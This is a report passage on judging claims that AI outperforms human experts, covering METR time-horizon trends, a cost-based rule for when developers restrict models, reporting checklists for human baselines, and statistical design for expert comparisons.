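*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that horizons now double about every 3.6 months and that public models reach horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Models usually match or beat the skilled humans METR tested on its coding and optimisation tasks.

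Results on tasks that need judgement are weaker. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design AI evaluations for its own research, and its staff found none good enough to use. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was "borderline above the bar" on that task, while every model a year earlier had been clearly below it. Models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. There were only a few such tasks, so it is hard to tell how fast models are improving at this kind of work.

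Horizons are calculated from human completion times, and most of those times in the new set of tasks are estimates. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A horizon of 27 hours could therefore be between 12 and 62. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, and at 3.6 months per doubling, a factor of 2.3 shifts the date at which a model reaches any given horizon by only about four months. The data are therefore better evidence for how fast horizons are growing than for whether a model has reached a particular horizon, which is what a policy threshold depends on.

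Tenfold increases in an AI's time horizon aren't all equally hard to achieve. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time it takes humans. Difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

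Skilled people also fail at long tasks, so a 50% success rate isn't a human standard. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* looks for the task length at which the AI's success rate falls below that of METR's human testers, and suggests that AI will reach human level in roughly 2026 or 2027. The horizon estimate is very fragile. A discussion of the analysis is titled *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, which is more than 800,000 years. If well-motivated people could do about twice as well as METR's testers on the longest tasks, the horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 would be 35.9 minutes, but the estimated date of human-level performance would move only from early to late 2026.

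Better human data would help, but it is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that two human attempts at each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialists' time and could easily cost more than a million dollars.

Even then, METR's tasks would be tidier than most jobs. Faisal reports an analysis by the author Ramez Naam, who used internal data from Google and OpenAI to estimate how long a real task can be if models are to succeed 80% of the time. He got about 9 minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times higher, respectively. A long horizon gives reason to suspect, but doesn't establish, that a model could replace an entry-level researcher.

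### When to act on uncertain evidence

Waiting for proof is itself a decision with a cost. Let p be the probability that a model has passed a threshold. Restricting the model is a false alarm if it hasn't passed, and leaving it unrestricted is a miss if it has. The expected cost of restricting is (1 − p) × the cost of a false alarm, and the expected cost of waiting is p × the cost of a miss. Restricting is cheaper when:

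p > cost of a false alarm/(cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If a miss is nine times as harmful as a false alarm, the probability threshold for acting is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. The threshold is 50% if the two are equally harmful, and 1% if a miss is 99 times as harmful.

When weighing a miss against a false alarm, only the harm that acting would have prevented should count. If a restriction would prevent just half of the harm, a miss is 4.5 times as bad as a false alarm instead of nine times, and the probability threshold for acting rises to 18%.

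Suppose a policy threshold is met when an AI does at least as well as a panel of experts, and an AI gets 70 of 100 questions right while the panel gets 74. The paired standard error is 4.7 points, so the difference isn't statistically significant. With a flat prior, there is about a 20% chance that the AI is truly at least as good as the panel, so the developer should restrict the model under the 10% rule. With the same percentages on 1,000 questions, the standard error would be 1.5 points and the chance would fall below 1%.

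If a small test fails to show that an AI outperforms experts, that is very weak evidence that the AI is safe. Suppose there is a 30% chance that an AI is 6 points better than the experts and a 70% chance that it is equal to them. A test of 100 questions will miss a 6-point lead about three times in four. If the test shows no significant lead, the chance that the AI is better falls only from 30% to 25%.

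Test scores also tend to understate what a model will be able to do. Users may find better prompts or tools than the developer did, and a newer model may be released before anyone finishes analysing the current one. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, a six-month-old result understates the current frontier by a factor of about three.

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards because it couldn't rule out that the model had passed the company's threshold for weapons risks, though it hadn't established this. OpenAI did much the same for ChatGPT agent two months later.

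The rule can also turn a forecast into a deadline. The institute's projection implied a 10% chance that AI would reach parity on ForecastBench by about May 2026, half a year before the central date. If parity were a dangerous capability, work on safeguards that took six months to build would have had to start by November 2025.

### Advertising and deployment

The balance of harms is reversed for a company that advertises its AI as equal to doctors, or a hospital that uses it in their place. Deploying an AI that is worse than they think harms patients, while waiting for more evidence about one that is as good as they hope delays its use. If wrongly deploying an AI is nine times as bad as wrongly waiting, then by the same formula they should deploy it only if the chance that it is good enough is above 90%.

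An AI with a 60% chance of matching experts should face restrictions on dangerous uses, and it also shouldn't replace experts or be sold as their equal. These decisions are consistent because the probability is the same but the consequences of being wrong differ. A developer is inconsistent if it advertises "no significant difference from experts" but treats "not significantly better than experts" as reassuring in a safety report.

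The cost of delay isn't always small. Where patients have no doctor, the bar for deployment should be lower.

### The objection to low bars

Restricting every model with at least a 10% chance of having passed a threshold will lead to many needless restrictions. When the chance is exactly 10%, nine in ten restrictions will be false alarms. A false alarm can delay a useful product or block legitimate researchers from asking about the pathogens they study, and repeated false alarms may lead people to ignore a real one. Critics can also argue that nobody knows how much harm would result from failing to restrict a model that has passed the threshold, so anyone who wants a restriction can justify it by imagining a large enough disaster.

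The formula includes the harm done by false alarms. Critics who think restrictions do more damage can assign that harm a higher value. If a miss is only three times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 25%. The value will be a guess, but a developer that waits for proof is also guessing how the harms compare, usually without publishing the guess.

Developers can also vary restrictions with the probability that a model has passed the threshold. A developer might monitor requests on a few dangerous topics at 10% and hold back a release only at 50%, because an unnecessary delay costs far more than unnecessary monitoring. It can lift a restriction once a larger test shows that the model is well below the threshold. If there is a 20% chance that a model has passed, restricting it has an 80% chance of being a false alarm, so a study that settled the question would be worth paying up to 80%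 of the cost of a false alarm. For a company whose delayed release would cost tens of millions of dollars, a million-dollar human baseline is cheap. A low bar for restrictions gives developers a reason to run large tests, while a rule that requires proof of danger rewards small ones.

The objection is much stronger against thresholds that have little to do with harm. An AI might have a 99% chance of outscoring virologists on written questions but only a 2% chance of enabling a novice to do anything dangerous. Applying the 10% rule to the 99% figure would restrict the model for the wrong reason. The probability in the formula has to be that of the dangerous ability, and a comparison with experts is only part of the evidence for it.

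## What a report of such a claim should contain

Readers can check a comparison between an AI and experts only if the researchers describe it fully, and many researchers don't. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 115 human baselines from published evaluations of AI models. They used recommendations from measurement theory and earlier work on AI evaluation to write a checklist for designing, running and reporting a baseline. In their lay summary, they conclude that most comparisons "aren't very trustworthy". Many studies tested too few people, or gave people and AI systems tasks that were not really the same.

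That paper argues for stricter standards, and a reader who wanted looser ones might judge the 115 baselines less harshly. But some gaps are hard to defend by any standard. In the audit by *HumanVQA*, 28 of the 49 reports with a human baseline don't say how many people took the test.

The same project shows how much the missing details can matter. Volunteers answered 960 questions about images under four sets of conditions. They got 66.9% right when they saw the image for 80 milliseconds before reading the question, and 81.0% when they read the question first and had unlimited time to look. Of the 20 AI models tested, 13 beat people under the first of these conditions, but only 6 did under the second. A report that gave "human accuracy" without the conditions could support either result.

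*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three safety reports on leading AI models from spring 2025 with the standard *STREAM (ChemBio)* and found that they differed noticeably from it. Unlike most other checklists, STREAM includes an item on what evidence would show that the developer's conclusion is false.

### Medical reporting guidelines

Medical researchers have used reporting guidelines since the 1990s. The best known is CONSORT, a checklist for randomised trials. Four newer guidelines apply to AI:

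- STARD-AI is for studies of diagnostic accuracy. Sounderajah, Guni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*, consulted more than 240 people and added or changed 18 items in an older checklist.
- CONSORT-AI, published in 2020 in *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence*, adds 14 items about AI to the 37 general ones in CONSORT.
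- DECIDE-AI is for early clinical studies of AI that advises clinicians. *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?* reproduces the checklist and uses it to score studies of eye disease.
- TRIPOD-LLM is for medical studies of language models. Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues (2025), in *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models*, set out 19 items with 50 subitems and plan regular updates.

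| Guideline | Useful items | Gaps for a comparison with experts |
|---|---|---|
| STARD-AI | Reference standard, intended sample size, confidence intervals, commercial interests | No item on a human comparison group, a margin or repeated runs |
| CONSORT-AI | AI version, users' expertise, analysis of errors | No item on system prompts or model settings |
| DECIDE-AI | Intended users, place in patients' care, human factors | Concerns clinicians who use an AI, not clinicians who compete with one |
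| TRIPOD-LLM | Version, prompts, settings, graders' qualifications and agreement | No item on the reason for the sample size, and very little on human baselines |

TRIPOD-LLM comes closest, but only one of its 50 subitems mentions comparison with humans, and that subitem also covers comparisons with other models and benchmarks. A study could satisfy it with one sentence about five doctors chosen because they were available. The gaps are understandable, since these guidelines are mainly about whether an AI is accurate or helps patients, and a study can establish either without showing that the AI outperforms a doctor.

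There are now so many checklists that Huo, Collins and colleagues published a guide to choosing one, *Reporting guidelines for studies involving generative artificial intelligence applications*. Completing a checklist doesn't make a study valid. *Safety, accuracy, information quality, readability, and supportive communication of LLM-based chatbots* tested five chatbots on questions about mouth ulcers. It followed a checklist called CHART, but notes that it did not treat this as validation of its method.

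### Do guidelines change what researchers report?

The evidence that guidelines help is mostly observational. Turner, Shamseer and colleagues (2012), in *Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting*, summarised evaluations of 16,604 trials. Journals that endorsed CONSORT published more complete reports on 25 of 27 measures, although the difference was statistically significant for only five. For one of those five, researchers explained their sample size about 61% more often in endorsing journals. But careful researchers may prefer those journals, so the endorsement may not have caused the differences.

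The results for AI trials have the same weakness. *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions* (Martindale, Llewellyn and colleagues, 2024) found that a typical trial that cited CONSORT-AI met 96% of the guideline's items, compared with 84% for trials that cited no guideline. Only 20% of the 65 trials reported the version of the AI, and only 3 of the 52 journals that published them recommended or required CONSORT-AI.

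Trials of chatbots and similar systems aren't much better. *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI* (Ko, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) examined 74 reports published up to April 2026. Only 17 fully reported the version of the system, and only 9 cited CONSORT-AI. Omitting the version is a serious problem for a language model, because readers can't tell whether "GPT" means a current model or one from three years ago.

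Three groups have run randomised experiments on ways to improve reporting:

| Experiment | What researchers tried | Gain in completeness, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Blanco and colleagues, 24 manuscripts | A specialist checked eight items and sent requests to the authors | 1.43 items out of 8 (0.31 to 2.58) |
| Speich and colleagues, 243 trial reports | Journals reminded peer reviewers of ten items | 2.7 percentage points (−2.6 to 8.0) |
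| Speich and colleagues, 178 trial protocols | The same, with a different list of items | 0.5 points (−5.2 to 6.3) |
| Struthers and colleagues, 37 manuscripts | Authors received a writing template | 6.9 points (−4.6 to 18.4) |

*Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness* (Speich, Mann and colleagues, 2023) concludes that the reminders are not useful. Its intervals are consistent with a small benefit but rule out a large one. *There is no reliable evidence that providing authors with customized article templates* (Struthers, Harwood and colleagues, 2025) can't rule out even a large benefit from the templates, because the researchers received 37 of the 206 manuscripts they wanted.

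Of these, only the specialist's check clearly worked. It took an average of 87 minutes per manuscript (Blanco, Schroter and colleagues, 2020, *Effect of an editorial intervention to improve the completeness of reporting*). The experiment was small and took place at one journal, but it suggests that a standard for AI claims needs somebody to check each report against it. That check would take very little work compared with testing the experts.

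### A proposed standard

None of the guidelines above covers everything a reader needs to judge a claim that an AI outperforms experts. The standard below, which no organisation has adopted, draws on their items and on the problems critics have found in published comparisons.

| Item | What to report | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The exact claim, and a margin fixed in advance | Researchers could otherwise pick the claim that fits the result |
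| AI | Version, prompts, settings, tools and number of runs | Another version or prompt may score differently |
| Experts | Number, qualifications, recruitment, pay, time, practice and tools | An AI can beat one group and lose to another |
| Questions | Source, method of selection, mix of types, dropped questions and checks for leakage | The mix can decide the winner, and a leaked answer requires no skill |
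| Grading | Source of the correct answers, graders, blinding and agreement | A biased grader can create a lead |
| Plan | Main analysis, date of registration, stopping rule and minimum detectable difference | Readers can see what the study could have missed |
| Comparisons | Every system, prompt, score and subgroup that researchers tried | The best of many results is partly luck |
| Uncertainty | An interval for the difference that includes variation between experts | Other experts might have scored higher or lower |
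| Data | Results for each question, for the AI and for each expert | Other people can repeat the analysis |
| Conflicts | Funding, commercial ties and any power to veto or delay publication | A developer gains from a good result |

Future models may train on any questions that researchers release, which would make the test less useful. Researchers can instead publish the grades and leave the questions with an independent body. For dangerous information, STREAM similarly recommends that the developer show the details to a third party, such as a government AI institute, and publish a statement from it.

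Researchers should register the plan before they collect any results. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for describing AI tests, includes an item on whether the developers published their design even earlier, before they built the test. Plans can still change for good reasons. Blanco and colleagues replaced their planned statistical test with one that needed weaker assumptions, and they listed the change in the paper so readers could judge whether it had helped the result.

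### Which words the evidence supports

A full report is of little use to people who see only the headline. The scale below, also a proposal, links common wordings of the claim to the evidence each one needs.

| Wording | Evidence required |
|---|---|
| "Scored higher than these experts on this test" | Both sides answered the same questions, and the researchers scored them in the same way |
| "Outperforms these experts on questions like these" | The questions are a fair sample without leakage, and the interval for the AI's lead is above zero |
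| "Is no worse than experts like these on such questions" | The experts are a fair sample too, and an interval that includes variation between them is above the negative margin |
| "Is at parity with experts like these on such questions" | The same, with the whole interval inside the margin in both directions |
| "Outperforms experts like these on such questions" | The same, with the whole interval above zero |
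| "Outperforms practising experts" | The AI also does better on ordinary cases at work, against experts with their usual tools and colleagues, on outcomes that matter to patients or clients, at more than one site |

A study that meets none of the conditions for a general claim should state that it did not show which side was better. The developers of the AIA Forecaster, who set no margin, should have used that wording instead of claiming equality with superforecasters. Microsoft's diagnosis result is much stronger and could support the fifth wording for generalist physicians, but only with the words "working alone on simulated cases" added.

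The requirement in the last row is deliberately hard to meet, but researchers can test an AI against it without first replacing experts, which would be reckless. They can run the AI alongside the experts, keep its answers from everyone involved in the case, and compare both sets of answers with the outcome once it is known. That would cover everything except the effect of acting on the AI's advice, which takes a randomised trial to measure.

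### The standard filled in

Suppose a company wants to compare its AI with employment lawyers on questions from a free legal advice line. All details and numbers here are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The AI is no worse than employment lawyers, with a margin of 5 percentage points. If it passes, the researchers will test whether it is better. |
| AI | The version of 2 March, with web search, one fixed prompt and three runs per question |
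| Experts | 60 lawyers, from 150 whom the researchers picked at random from a professional directory and invited. Each answers 32 questions in 8 hours, with their usual research tools but no AI, for an hourly fee and a bonus for accuracy. |
| Questions | 960, drawn at random from 4,100 enquiries that arrived after 2 March. Someone who had seen no answers replaced 14 ambiguous ones. A search of the AI's browsing logs found no leaks. |
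| Grading | Three specialists agreed on the correct answers beforehand. Two other lawyers marked each response without knowing who wrote it, and agreed 93% of the time (kappa 0.80). |
| Plan | Registered on 1 April, with a minimum detectable difference of 5.0 points and no early stopping |
| Comparisons | One AI and one main score. The researchers tried six prompts on 100 other questions, and label results for four legal topics as exploratory. |
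| Uncertainty | AI 79%, lawyers 76%, a lead of 3 points (95% interval −0.5 to 6.5) |
| Data | All grades are public, by question and by anonymous lawyer. A university keeps the questions. |
| Conflicts | The company paid for the study but could not veto or delay publication. |

Two lawyers answer each question, and the researchers average the two lawyers' grades. They assume that the difference between the AI's grade and this average has a standard deviation of 45 points across questions, and that true accuracy has a standard deviation of 8 points across lawyers. With 960 questions and 60 lawyers, the standard error is √(45²/960 + 8²/60) = 1.78 points.

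The interval lies above −5, so the company can say that its AI is no worse than employment lawyers like these on such questions. It can't claim parity, because the interval extends above +5, or superiority, because the interval includes zero.

If the researchers left out the variation between lawyers, the interval would run from 0.2 to 5.8, and the company could say only that its AI outperforms these 60 lawyers on similar questions.

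The report also shows that 90 of the 150 lawyers declined. The busiest and most successful ones may have been the least willing to spend a day on the test, and the interval doesn't account for this possible bias.

### The cost of experts

One objection is that few researchers can afford all this. At $200 an hour, the 480 hours of lawyers' time in the invented study would cost $96,000, not including grading.

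Some of the improvement requires almost no extra resources. The table shows the smallest difference the study could reliably detect if the same 480 hours were divided among different numbers of lawyers.

| Lawyers | Hours each | Minimum detectable difference |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 32 | 7.1 points |
| 60 | 8 | 5.0 points |
| 120 | 4 | 4.6 points |

Recruiting more experts takes extra work, but it is usually a better use of money than asking a few experts to answer hundreds of questions. Researchers with a small budget can also make a smaller claim, such as "The model scored higher than these five lawyers on this test," which doesn't require a large sample and is still worth publishing.

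Several research teams could share one expert baseline. HumanVQA's participants were volunteers, not experts, but its team plans to release all 35,136 of their answers and the materials for repeating the experiment, so other researchers can test new models on the same questions. If ten companies split the cost of the lawyers' answers in the invented study, each would pay $9,600.

A shared baseline works only if the new AI faces the same questions in the same format. HumanVQA usually offered two answers per question. When researchers restored the original choices on some questions, people's accuracy fell by 16 to 21 points. On V*, a test of finding small details in large images, the published human score is 98.95%, but HumanVQA's participants never scored above 60.6%. Their screens may have been too small, and HumanVQA included only some of the V* questions, so the published score could still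 be sound. Without a record of the test conditions, nobody can tell which human score to compare with a new model's.

Shared baselines also go out of date, as the 2024 superforecaster scores on ForecastBench have. Experts improve or get better tools, and the questions leak into training data. Metaculus avoids this by testing its professional forecasters on new questions in each contest. A cheaper option is to recruit a few new experts each year and give them a mix of old and new questions. Their answers to the old questions would show whether experts' performance had changed, and the new questions would be ones no AI had seen.

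### Stopping early

Sequential designs save money by checking the results partway through and stopping if the answer is already clear. Medical researchers have long used them in clinical trials, and *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (2026) applies them to AI models. Because the results are checked more than once, each check needs a stricter significance threshold.

Suppose the researchers in the invented study test for superiority twice, first after half the questions and half the lawyers, and again at the end. They can keep the overall false positive rate at 5% by requiring a p-value below 0.029 each time. If the AI is truly 10 points better, they will stop halfway about 96% of the time and save 240 hours of lawyers' work. If it is 3 points better, they will stop halfway about 16% of the time.

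Tests that compare AI models with one another show the same pattern. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) used a sequential method to find the top three of 395 models on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test. It needed only 6.2% of the full evaluation, because most of the models were far below the top. When only the best twenty models were compared, it needed 31%. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to shorten tests, warns that close contests may need almost all the questions. Sequential designs are therefore least helpful for claims of parity, where the two sides are close by definition.

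### Models that change during the study

Developers often replace a model before researchers finish testing it, so a company may be selling a different model by the time it publishes its result.

Researchers can write the plan before the model exists, which is meant to stop them from trying different models and prompts until one gives the result they want. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) describes a trial of this approach. The team first tested 14 existing models. On 25 March 2026 it registered its methods and a rule that future models had to be mid-tier conversational models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI, excluding small and specialised versions. Grok 4.20 was the first model to qualify, and the team used it for the main test. It then ran the same protocol on five more models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

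The same approach would work for comparisons with experts. The lawyers could answer the questions in spring, and the researchers could run whichever model the company released next, under the registered plan. Collecting the experts' answers takes months, but running a new model may take only a day. The questions would have to stay private until then, and the new model's search tool could still find information that the lawyers didn't have.

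Researchers can also compare the old AI with the new one, which takes no more of the lawyers' time. If the new version does at least as well on the same questions, the earlier result probably still holds. Without that comparison, the company should advertise the result only for the version tested. A newer model is usually better, but a change to its prompt or search tool can make it worse at a particular job.
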